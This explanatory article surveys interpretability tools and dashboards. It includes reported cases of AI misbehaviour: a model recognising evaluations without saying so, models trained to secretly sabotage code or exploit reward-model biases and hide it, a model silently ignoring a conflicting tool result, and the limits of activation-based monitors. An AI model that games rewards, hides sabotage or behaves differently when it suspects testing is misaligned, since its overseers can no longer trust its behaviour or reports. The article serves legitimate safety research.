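The best-known attribution graph is of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, completing a couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line, although a model that writes one token at a time could have waited until the last word to look for a rhyme. Arrows ran from the rabbit features to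 the final word and to earlier words in the second line.

The diagram alone would be weak evidence of planning. People had supplied the label "rabbit", the arrows described the substitute model, and a feature for rabbits might be active only because the first line mentions a carrot. The researchers therefore altered the features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they also added "green", the line ended "freeing it from the garden's green". The model finished with the injected word in about 70 per cent of the cases they tested. The same change at other positions had hardly any effect.

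After the researchers injected the feature, the model wrote a different sentence that led up to "green" grammatically. If the feature had only made "green" more likely, the model might have added the word to the end of the same sentence about hunger. The change is good evidence for intent in the working sense, because the planned word shaped the words before it. In the other 30 per cent of cases, the plan may have involved features the researchers didn't alter, or the model may have found its rhyme in some other way.

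The evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku covers one word, less than a line ahead, in rhyming verse. Hanna and Ameisen, who also found planning in their experiments with "a" and "an", tested the Qwen-3 models on couplets. Those models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. The result for Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore doesn't show how language models in general write verse.

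### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter. Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand a graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

Some of the failures come from the way the graphs are made. The software holds the attention weights fixed, so when a model answers a question by attending to the right name earlier in the text, the graph shows information arriving from that name but not why the model attended to it. When the transcoder has no feature for an important concept, an arrow may start from an error term, which no one can interpret. A graph for one prompt also can't show that the model uses the same mechanism on another, and a different set of features might produce a different graph that fits the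 answer equally well.

A feature with a clear label may still have little effect on a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour. People usually name a feature after the texts that activate it, and those texts don't show its downstream connections.

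Google DeepMind's interpretability team questioned the larger ambition behind such diagrams. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues explained that they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems where they could measure progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's own research on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognised that it was being evaluated, in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. This suggests that someone who wants to detect or change one property may not need a diagram of all the steps, though it does not refute the rhyme experiment.

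### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both models to reduce the error:

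error = ‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

Here *h* is the activation, *V* is the verbaliser and *R* is the reconstructor. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the error from always guessing the average activation.

Suppose activations have two dimensions, the average activation is (0, 0), and the one to be described is (3, 4). Guessing the average gives a squared error of 3² + 4² = 25. If the reconstructor produces (3, 1) from the description, the squared error is 3² = 9 and the score is 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. The published autoencoders score between 0.6 and 0.8 on average. The reconstruction in this example gets the first coordinate exactly right but misses most of the second, so a description with a score in that range could still omit what an investigator most needs to know.

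Unlike a probe, the verbaliser doesn't need anyone to name a property in advance. This helped when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when "champagne" replaced "vodka". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated replies, and they later found such examples. The descriptions had revealed how the model interpreted its context. It seems to have guessed the user's native language from certain words in the prompt, and a heatmap could have highlighted those words but not the guess.

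Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the rhyme experiment on Opus 4.6. The description at the line break suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". In that description, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers used the difference between them to steer the model. When they steered strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

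The researchers acknowledge that the edit may just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took the description of an activation from the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered with the difference between the two versions. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered in a random direction. The edit contained no number for the model to repeat, so the description had probably captured something that influenced the choice. The behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

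### False details and borrowed prose

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model has just read. For the couplet, they mentioned earlier lines that didn't exist, including "Here is a verse that's short and sweet." For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king the passage doesn't mention. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

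Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims in the written descriptions were true more often when they concerned a passage's general theme than when they concerned names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. These findings all concern claims about the input, which a person can check, and may not carry over to claims about what the model suspects or wants.

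The readable style also comes from outside the activation. When the researchers started with plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a token. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and write short analyses of what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each one, then trained the verbaliser to imitate these analyses. They say the prompt they gave Claude "deliberately leads the witness". This first stage already gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Some early runs that skipped it degenerated into garbled text even though their scores rose.

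The garbled runs show that a description can score well without being readable. Readability came from the analyses the model imitated, much as a generated image looks natural because of the constraints placed on it. The researchers also checked whether the descriptions contained a private code shared by the two models. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information is evidently in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the writing got steadily worse during training.

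The most important use so far is to detect when a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't write this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and had another model flag any that referred to a test. It flagged descriptions in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations. The rate of flags was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 actual evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected a test. Steering Opus 4.6 towards the idea of being tested raised the rate and steering it away lowered it. More realistic prompts also tended to lower the rate.

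These changes all went in the expected direction, which is good evidence that the method detects something related to the suspicion, but the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. In a scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the model wrote about its suspicion in more transcripts than the method flagged, apparently because the 50 tokens usually missed the few places where the suspicion showed. A low rate therefore doesn't show that the model believed the scenario was real.

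### The words a model is disposed to say

In July 2026, Anthropic presented a second way of turning activations into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists single words instead of writing sentences. For each layer, the software calculates how a slight change in an activation would affect the model's output at that token and at later ones. It averages the result over many positions in 1,000 texts. The average is a matrix, *J*, which the lens applies to any new activation *h*:

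scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

Here *W* is the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The viewer sees the highest-scoring words, which are the ones such an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across many contexts.

Every token in the model's vocabulary thus has its own direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of activations that are sums of a small number of these directions, with positive weights. The researchers have to choose how many directions to allow, and they call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

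When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote out the numbers. The lens also listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply, and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". According to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), "bridge" and "California" appeared when Claude was told to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence.

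Other examples bear on alignment. Axios reports that in a model secretly trained to sabotage code, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of ordinary coding responses. In another model, trained to exploit the biases of the software that scored its answers, it showed "reward" and "bias". The researchers already knew what they had trained these models to do, so they could tell that the words mattered. In an unfamiliar model, "secretly" might have a harmless source, such as a program that handles passwords.

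In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the scenario as artificial. In a further experiment, the researchers removed those representations and malicious behaviour sometimes emerged, which is causal evidence that the representations affected the model's behaviour. A viewer who saw only the original answers would have judged the model too favourably. The list of words alone would not have revealed this either, because it doesn't show how the model would behave without those representations.

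Anthropic explains to the public that an active J-space pattern means "the word is on its mind". This claims more than the calculation measures, which is an average tendency to say the word. The research partly supports the phrase, since models with the J-space suppressed still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. But it also shows that much of the processing happens outside the J-space. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the work, describes an intervention on the concept "Spanish" that disrupted explicit report and flexible reasoning but left automatic language processing intact. A word's absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

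The lens has other known faults. It can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. In roughly the first third of a model's layers the words are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they mainly predict the next token. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found, in the October *Circuits Updates*, that some positions in the 1,000 texts give very noisy results, which corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, calculates a matrix for each cluster and learns how to weight the matrices, which mostly means discarding the bad ones. It showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. It also removes words it treats as spurious, which partly explains why its lists look cleaner.

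### Where Anthropic now puts its effort

Jack Lindsey, who led the 2025 study of the rhyme, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction. The team had mainly tried to understand models completely, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey says it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

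One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is a series of incidents, including cyberattacks by AI on real people and systems. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its context led to its decision.

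Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitoring deployed models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That caution seems right given the errors in the descriptions. A monitor that gets details wrong can still pick out conversations for closer inspection, but the lack of a flag isn't good evidence that nothing is wrong.

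The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens takes much less compute because it needs only one matrix per layer and the model's usual output step, but it produces a list of words instead of an explanation.

### What arrows and sentences leave out

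A case from the safety testing of Opus 4.6 shows how the two formats can complement each other. Researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The written descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

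An attribution graph then showed that a feature for "ends in 91", already active when the model read the problem, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. The descriptions could not have shown this, because each one covers a single activation and doesn't trace how information moves between tokens and layers. They also don't show which part of the activation led to a particular phrase. But the graph could show that the model recognised its report as inaccurate only if the feature dictionary contained something close to that idea.

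Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. Its training included invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, the software that scores answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit those biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. Sparse autoencoder features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. Agents with access to the written descriptions found the connection without the model's training data.

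This success also shows how hard it can be to tell where a fluent explanation comes from. Some descriptions named the Oxford study, although it did not appear in the texts used to train the autoencoder. The verbaliser had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights already contained knowledge of the study. The activation may have represented the study, or the verbaliser may have detected a recipe with chocolate in it and added the study from its own weights. The agents learned something true about the model either way, but the text described the activation only in the first case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves warn that a verbaliser could infer more than an activation contains and describe structure that isn't there.

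A written description can therefore add a story that isn't in the model, just as a diagram can, and the addition may be harder to spot. In an attribution graph, error terms mark some of the gaps, and a reader can check a label against the texts that activate the feature. A description presents the accurate theme and the invented king in the same confident prose. However, anyone can edit a description, which is a practical advantage. A researcher could delete the Oxford study from it, convert both versions back into activations and steer the model with the difference. If the model's habits didn't change, that would be a reason to doubt that the study was influencing them at that point.

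## Charts that show a chatbot's traits and assumptions to its users

Attribution graphs and written descriptions are tools for researchers, but a few groups have shown measurements of a model's internals to ordinary users in a small chart beside the chat window. Each bar or wedge has a familiar label, such as "female", "honest" or "sycophantic" (inclined to tell people what they want to hear). These charts are easy to read, but whether the labels fit the numbers depends on how the researchers found the directions they measure in the model's internals and what they checked them against.

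### How TalkTuner reads a model's assumptions

Chatbots tend to adapt their answers to what a conversation suggests about the user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows a chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. It runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. All four estimates start as "unknown". As the conversation goes on, the dashboard shows the most likely category for each, with a percentage.

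To train linear probes for these attributes, the researchers needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. They found no suitable collection, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 13,900 conversations, each with an imaginary user of a given age, gender, education or class. They then used GPT-4 to label the attributes from the text. Its labels matched the assigned ones 88 per cent of the time for age, 93 per cent for gender and 95 per cent for class, but it often couldn't determine education. The researchers dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

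To take a reading, the software adds the start of a sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and records the activation *x* at the last token. For each category, a probe then computes

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*·*θ*))

Here *θ* is the direction the probe has learned, and *x*·*θ* measures the activation along it. A value of 0 gives *p* = 0.5, and a value of 2 gives *p* = 0.88, or 88 per cent. This percentage is the probe's confidence, though a user might mistake it for the model's.

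### Why the best readers were not the best controls

TalkTuner also lets users change the guess. When a user clicks an arrow beside "male", the software holds the model's assumption at male and the chatbot answers again. It does this by steering, which means adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations in ten of the model's layers.

Chen and colleagues trained a separate set of control probes for this purpose, using the activation at the end of the user's message, without the added sentence. To compare the two sets, they wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model in opposite directions, for example towards "female" and then "male", and asked GPT-4 to identify which answer came from which direction.

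| Attribute | Accuracy of reading probe | Accuracy of control probe | Steering success with reading probe | Steering success with control probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The reading probes were slightly more accurate, but the control probes steered better on every attribute. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the two sets were trained at different points in the text. The reading probes were trained at the end of the added sentence, where the model is about to name the user's age, while the control probes were trained at the end of an ordinary message, where it is about to answer a question about hair or flights. A direction found at that second point is more likely to affect such answers.

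A more general reason is that a probe can rely on patterns that the model doesn't use. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared trained probes with plain differences between average activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and for high-stakes situations, a trained probe detected the property best on new kinds of data, but the difference between averages steered the model most strongly. For sycophancy the reverse was true, perhaps because of how the examples were worded. They measured the effect of steering by asking the model whether a transcript was, for example, deceptive. Steering often changed that judgement but hardly changed the model's own behaviour.

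A dashboard that has both a bar and a control may therefore need two directions for one label. Moving the control then changes the model's answers along a somewhat different direction from the one the bar measures.

### Wrong about the user, right about the model

Nineteen people tried TalkTuner in Chen and colleagues' study. They asked for advice on a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan, first using an ordinary chat window, then the dashboard, and then the dashboard with controls. After six turns, the displayed age, gender and education matched participants' own reports 78 per cent of the time on average. Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4 per cent for men and 58.6 per cent for women.

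These percentages compare the dashboard with the user, not with the model, so they don't measure whether it is faithful. One man had said nothing about his gender, and the dashboard showed him as female. "It's actually suggesting dresses," he remarked. The guess was wrong, but it explained the answer he got, which a display of "male" would not have done. The researchers saw several such cases. If a model guesses badly, a faithful dashboard should score badly when compared with the user's true attributes.

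The probes' accuracy on the synthetic conversations is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a classifier with no access to the model did about as well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gave the same task to a classifier that counted short sequences of words and letters in the conversations. Its accuracy was 98 per cent for age, 92 for gender, 97 for education and 96 for socioeconomic status. The reading probes did no better, within the margin of error, and the control probes did slightly worse. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's, accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 per cent, which suggests that some of the clues came from the writing style of the model that invented the user.

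Garg concludes that the accuracies can't settle whether LLaMa2Chat has an internal representation of its user. The imaginary users had been written to reveal their attributes, so the probes could add almost nothing to what was already in the text. Chen and colleagues had pointed out that accuracy rose in deeper layers, as one would expect if the model were inferring the attribute rather than passing on the words.

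The steering results are stronger evidence, because counting words can't change a model's answers. When the researchers asked about transport to Hawaii, the model offered direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it replied that no direct flights were available. When a participant made the same change, the model shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Steering pushes the model strongly along the direction, though, so its unaltered guess about the user may have a smaller effect.

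Participants used the controls to look for stereotypes, and nearly half found biased answers. Three said they got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had inferred their traits correctly. That is a poor reason to trust an itinerary, since a model can infer a traveller's age correctly and still list a ferry that doesn't exist. Participants who lost trust after finding stereotyped answers had a better reason, because they had seen the answers change. Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the model's assumptions, and seven worried about privacy. Most of the participants were students or researchers with a technical background, so other users may react differently.

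### From persona vectors to a personality chart

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) presents an interface that displays the chatbot's traits, rather than its assumptions about the user as TalkTuner does. The interface is for people who design their own chatbot by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. It predicts the chatbot's personality from the prompt, before the chatbot has produced any text.

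The measurements use persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. To build the one for empathy in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, the researchers had Claude Haiku 3.5 write five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for compassion and the other for detachment. Claude also wrote 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job. Llama responded to each situation under all ten prompts, producing 400 responses. GPT-4.1-mini scored each response for empathy from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded responses that had not followed the system prompt. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each remaining response, then averaged the results within each group. The vector is the compassionate average minus the detached one.

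The result is a vector *b*. For a new system prompt, the software takes the activation *a* at the prompt's last token and computes the persona score

*s* = *a*·*b* / ‖*b*‖

which is the projection of *a* onto *b*. Dividing by ‖*b*‖, the length of *b*, means that a longer persona vector doesn't produce a higher score.

Raw scores still had very different ranges for different traits, so the researchers rescaled them. They had Claude write prompts that expressed each trait or its opposite as strongly as possible. They then divided positive scores by the highest score from these prompts, and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest. If the extremes for empathy were 8 and −2, a raw score of 4 would become 0.5 on the "empathetic" label, and a raw score of −1 would become 0.5 on "unempathetic". The two wedges would be equally long, although the first raw score is four times as far from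 zero as the second.

Each of the eight vectors gives two opposite labels, for 16 in total. The chart, called a sunburst, has an inner ring in three colours: green for traits the designers considered desirable, red for harmful ones and grey for neutral ones. Outside the ring, each label has a wedge that is longer when its score is higher. Karny and colleagues preferred this to a bar chart because a vertical list draws attention to the top items, while the jagged outline of a sunburst gives an impression of the whole personality at a glance.

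### How a wedge exaggerates a score

A wedge gets wider as it extends outwards, so its area grows faster than its length. Suppose the inner ring has a radius of 1, every wedge spans the same angle φ, and a wedge's length equals its score *s*. Its area is then

(φ/2) × [(1 + *s*)² − 1] = (φ/2) × (2*s* + *s*²)

The last bracket is 1.25 for a score of 0.5 and 3 for a score of 1, so doubling the score makes the coloured area 2.4 times as large. A reader who judges by the amount of red would therefore think a chatbot with a sycophancy score of 1 was more than twice as sycophantic as one with a score of 0.5.

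The designer could make area proportional to the score by setting the outer radius to √(1 + 3*s*). A score of 0.5 would then reach 1.58 and a score of 1 would reach 2, so the areas would be right but the lengths wrong. A bar of constant width gets both right. In the actual interface, users can avoid the distortion by hovering over a wedge to see the score as a percentage. "50 per cent sycophantic" means half the score of the most extreme prompt the researchers tried, but users may think that half the replies will be flattery, or that there is an even chance of it.

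### What the scores were tested against

To test the scores, Karny and colleagues had Claude write system prompts that expressed each trait at a level from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level. They measured how well a straight line related the requested level to the score using *R*², the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for.

| Traits | *R*² |
| --- | --- |
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
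| Sycophancy, encouraging | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 0.34 |

The traits that matter most for reliability have some of the weakest scores. Karny and colleagues suggest that hallucination is hard to produce on demand, whereas a model can easily be warm or cold when told to. They also chose to measure the layer with the highest average *R*² on these same prompts, which probably inflates the scores somewhat.

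A bigger limitation is that the test compares scores with instructions rather than with the chatbot's later behaviour. A prompt for maximum formality contains words about formality, so a program that counted words might also do well, as Garg's did on TalkTuner's conversations. A high *R*² shows that the score reflects the prompt's instructions, but a chatbot's designer wants to know whether the chatbot will follow them, which the test doesn't measure.

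Showing traits as pairs of opposites also means assuming that a negative score for one trait indicates the other. The "honest" wedge, for example, is the sycophancy score when it is negative, but a tactless chatbot can lie and an agreeable one can agree with something true.

### Eleven misjudged traits

Eighty people used the system to design a companion for emotional support. Before chatting, they predicted how strongly their prompt would activate each trait. About half then saw the sunburst, and the rest saw only a list of traits with definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could revise their prompt.

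Karny and colleagues could analyse 15 labels ("toxic" never registered), and predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of them. The table gives the nine largest differences as Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by its spread across participants. Values around 0.2 count as small and values above 0.8 as large.

| Overestimated | *d* | Underestimated | *d* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
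| Encouraging | 1.19 | Serious | 1.82 |
| Casual | 1.06 | Sycophantic | 0.42 |
| Honest | 1.06 | Formal | 0.35 |
| Funny | 1.04 | | |
| Factual | 0.98 | | |
| Empathetic | 0.74 | | |

Karny and colleagues conclude that people are too optimistic about the chatbots they design. But their study treats the persona scores as the truth, so some of the error may be in the scores rather than the predictions. The scale is also a likely cause of the mismatch. A participant who writes a kind, sensible prompt and predicts 9 out of 10 for empathy may be right about how kind the replies will sound, but the score will still be well below 0.9 if Claude's most extreme prompt was far more effusive. People's predictions rose and fell with the scores on all 15 labels, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy, so they seem to have had a fair idea of which prompts were more empathetic without knowing what the top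 of the scale meant. The researchers also note that converting the coarse ratings may have made predictions look more extreme than people intended.

### Whether trust rose for a good reason

People who saw the sunburst rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and were keen to use it again. They also trusted their chatbot more at the end than the other group did, at 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13 (*d* = 0.46, *p* = 0.042), but the increase in trust during the chat did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.437). Of the questionnaire's seven comparisons between the groups, counting both final answers and changes, only the one for final trust was significant. If there were no real effects, seven independent tests would have about a 30 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result. The tests here overlap, so that figure is only a rough guide, but the effect on trust needs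 to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

If the chart did make people trust their chatbots more, the increase had little to do with the chatbots being better. People with the chart wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 for people without it. The two groups' final chatbots had similar scores on every trait, and both groups felt equally able to predict unintended behaviour.

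Karny and colleagues interpret this as trust in a visible process, and argue that it supports informed consent. That argument would be good if the scores reliably predicted behaviour, but the team had tested the scores only on synthetic prompts. It would have helped to show a third group a sunburst chart of random scores. If that group's trust had also risen, the presence of a chart would explain the effect better than its content.

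*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that fluent, consistent and quick replies increase trust more than transparency does. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that either showed no "thinking" before its replies or showed thoughts worded to seem supportive or expert. How empathetic and trustworthy they rated it varied with the version they saw. A display that warns people can reduce trust. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in a chatbot's advice. After a debriefing, people who had used it intended to rely on the advice less than a control group did (*d* = −0.43).

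### A chart that changes with every message

The same team's next study got a different result for trust. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. The software now computes the scores after each user message, just before the reply. A second panel plots one trait through the conversation and marks the message that caused the biggest change.

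Each of the 246 participants had two ten-minute conversations. Nobody saw a chart in the first. In the second, some saw the updating chart, some saw a sunburst computed once from the system prompt, and some saw none. Participants rated the six traits after each conversation, and the researchers calculated

error = √[ (1/6) Σ (rating − score)² ]

with both ratings and scores on a scale from −1 to 1. Without a chart, the error was typically 0.6 to 0.7, and it was no lower after the conversation than before. Either chart reduced it modestly (*d* = −0.36), and the updating one did better than the fixed one (*d* = −0.32). People without a chart became more trusting and more confident that they could predict the chatbot, while those with a chart did not. One possible explanation for the contrast with the earlier study is that people were now monitoring somebody else's chatbot instead of designing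 their own.

The improvement means that people's ratings came closer to the scores they had been shown, so it reflects better understanding only to the extent that those scores are accurate. Karny and colleagues reply that participants could not simply copy the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation. This is a fair point about the effort involved, but people who combine many inaccurate scores will also end up closer to the average of those scores.

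The evidence for the new scores is better in one respect, since *R*² was at least 0.90 for all six traits. Three people also rated a sample of the test prompts, and their ratings were about one point from the requested level on a ten-point scale. Both checks again concern instructions. The researchers also simulated messages designed to bring out each trait. With an ordinary assistant prompt, messages meant to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, but those meant to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06, a change that users would hardly see in the chart's wedge.

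Some cases suggest that the empathy score depends on the topic. One participant asked about politics and retirement savings, and the score averaged −0.46. Another asked how to make friends and how to become an audiobook narrator, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest rating. The score was negative on every turn, so the study counts this rating as a large error by the participant. The score could equally be wrong, since it might fall whenever somebody asks for practical information.

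A third participant's experience supports the score. This person saw only the fixed chart, which showed mild empathy, yet found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The updated score, which the participant couldn't see, had dropped to −0.65 after a question about a retirement account. Asking outsiders to rate the transcripts without any chart would show how often the score doesn't match the replies.

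### Displays for deception, sycophancy and emotion

A chart of internals is most useful when it shows something the text does not. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compared activations with text as ways to detect sycophancy in models that reason in writing before they answer. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, activations were 15.2 per cent better than the text. In two Qwen models, they had little or no advantage unless the pull towards the user's opinion was strong. A designer would have to repeat this comparison for each model to know whether a sycophancy wedge shows anything that careful reading would not.

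Bajwa and Poesio built an interface that scores every token of a pasted conversation for deception, high stakes or sycophancy. They tested the probes that produce the scores but ran no user study. They measured how often a probe scored a random example with the property above a random example without it, so guessing would give 0.5. For deception, several probes scored a perfect 1.0 on examples like those in training. On a new set in which the same answer was deceptive or not depending only on the background, the best probe still reached 0.99. On another, in which models played characters with a reason to lie, the best reached only 0.71. The display would look equally precise in both cases, and users cannot tell which kind of conversation they are in.

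Emotions would be an obvious next subject for a chart. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that earlier research found 171 directions for emotion concepts in Claude. The study itself found a similar arrangement, from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, in two small open models. This is evidence that models represent emotion concepts, but not necessarily that they have anything like moods, since they also need those concepts to write about a sad character. Evidence from users mostly concerns steered text. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) describes a study of 190 people as the most comprehensive human evaluation of steering so far. The participants rated the emotional intensity and clarity of what a model wrote, which doesn't show how people would interpret a gauge marked "sadness".

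### What such a chart shows of alignment

TalkTuner's display is mainly evidence about context, because it can show what the model seems to have inferred about the user from the conversation. The inference is relevant to alignment when it leads the model to treat the user worse, as with the missing flights.

A trait chart is more directly related to alignment, because few people want a chatbot that is toxic or tells them only what they wish to hear. A high sycophancy score is a reason to ask the same question again without stating an opinion. A low score is much less informative, because the score moved so little in the simulations. A single wedge of the chart may also combine different failings. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes giving in to a user's false claim, which makes the chatbot wrong, from adopting a user's opinion after first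 staying neutral, which may only make it bland.

The chart can show only traits that somebody chose to measure. Neural Transparency has eight pairs of traits, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used persona vectors for 53 traits, including "resourceful" and "opportunistic". Even a chart with all 53 would not show the chatbot's aim. A chatbot that politely and warmly steered customers towards an expensive loan could have a sunburst full of green, because the scores measure its manner, not the outcome. The colours also reflect the designers' idea of good conduct. The 2026 version puts "romantic" in the red sector, which is sensible for a homework helper but not for a chatbot that helps somebody write a love story.

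Whoever runs the chatbot also controls the chart, and Karny and colleagues warn that a company could lower the displayed sycophancy to make its product look safer. Users would have some protection if they could test the display. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes an interface called Latent Mirror, in which people could suppress part of a model's representation of them and compare the answers before and after. TalkTuner's users could already do something similar by pinning an attribute. The sunburst has no such control. A user who doubts the "honest" wedge can rewrite the prompt and watch the wedge change, but can't find out whether the direction behind it affects the chatbot's honesty.

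## Pictures a model draws of itself

TalkTuner and Neural Transparency base their charts on measurements of the model's activations. Many people instead ask a chatbot to draw itself, its feelings or its relationship with them, without measuring anything. The pictures can be vivid, and users often believe they show what the chatbot privately thinks. Whether a picture could show this depends partly on which system draws it.

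### One model or two

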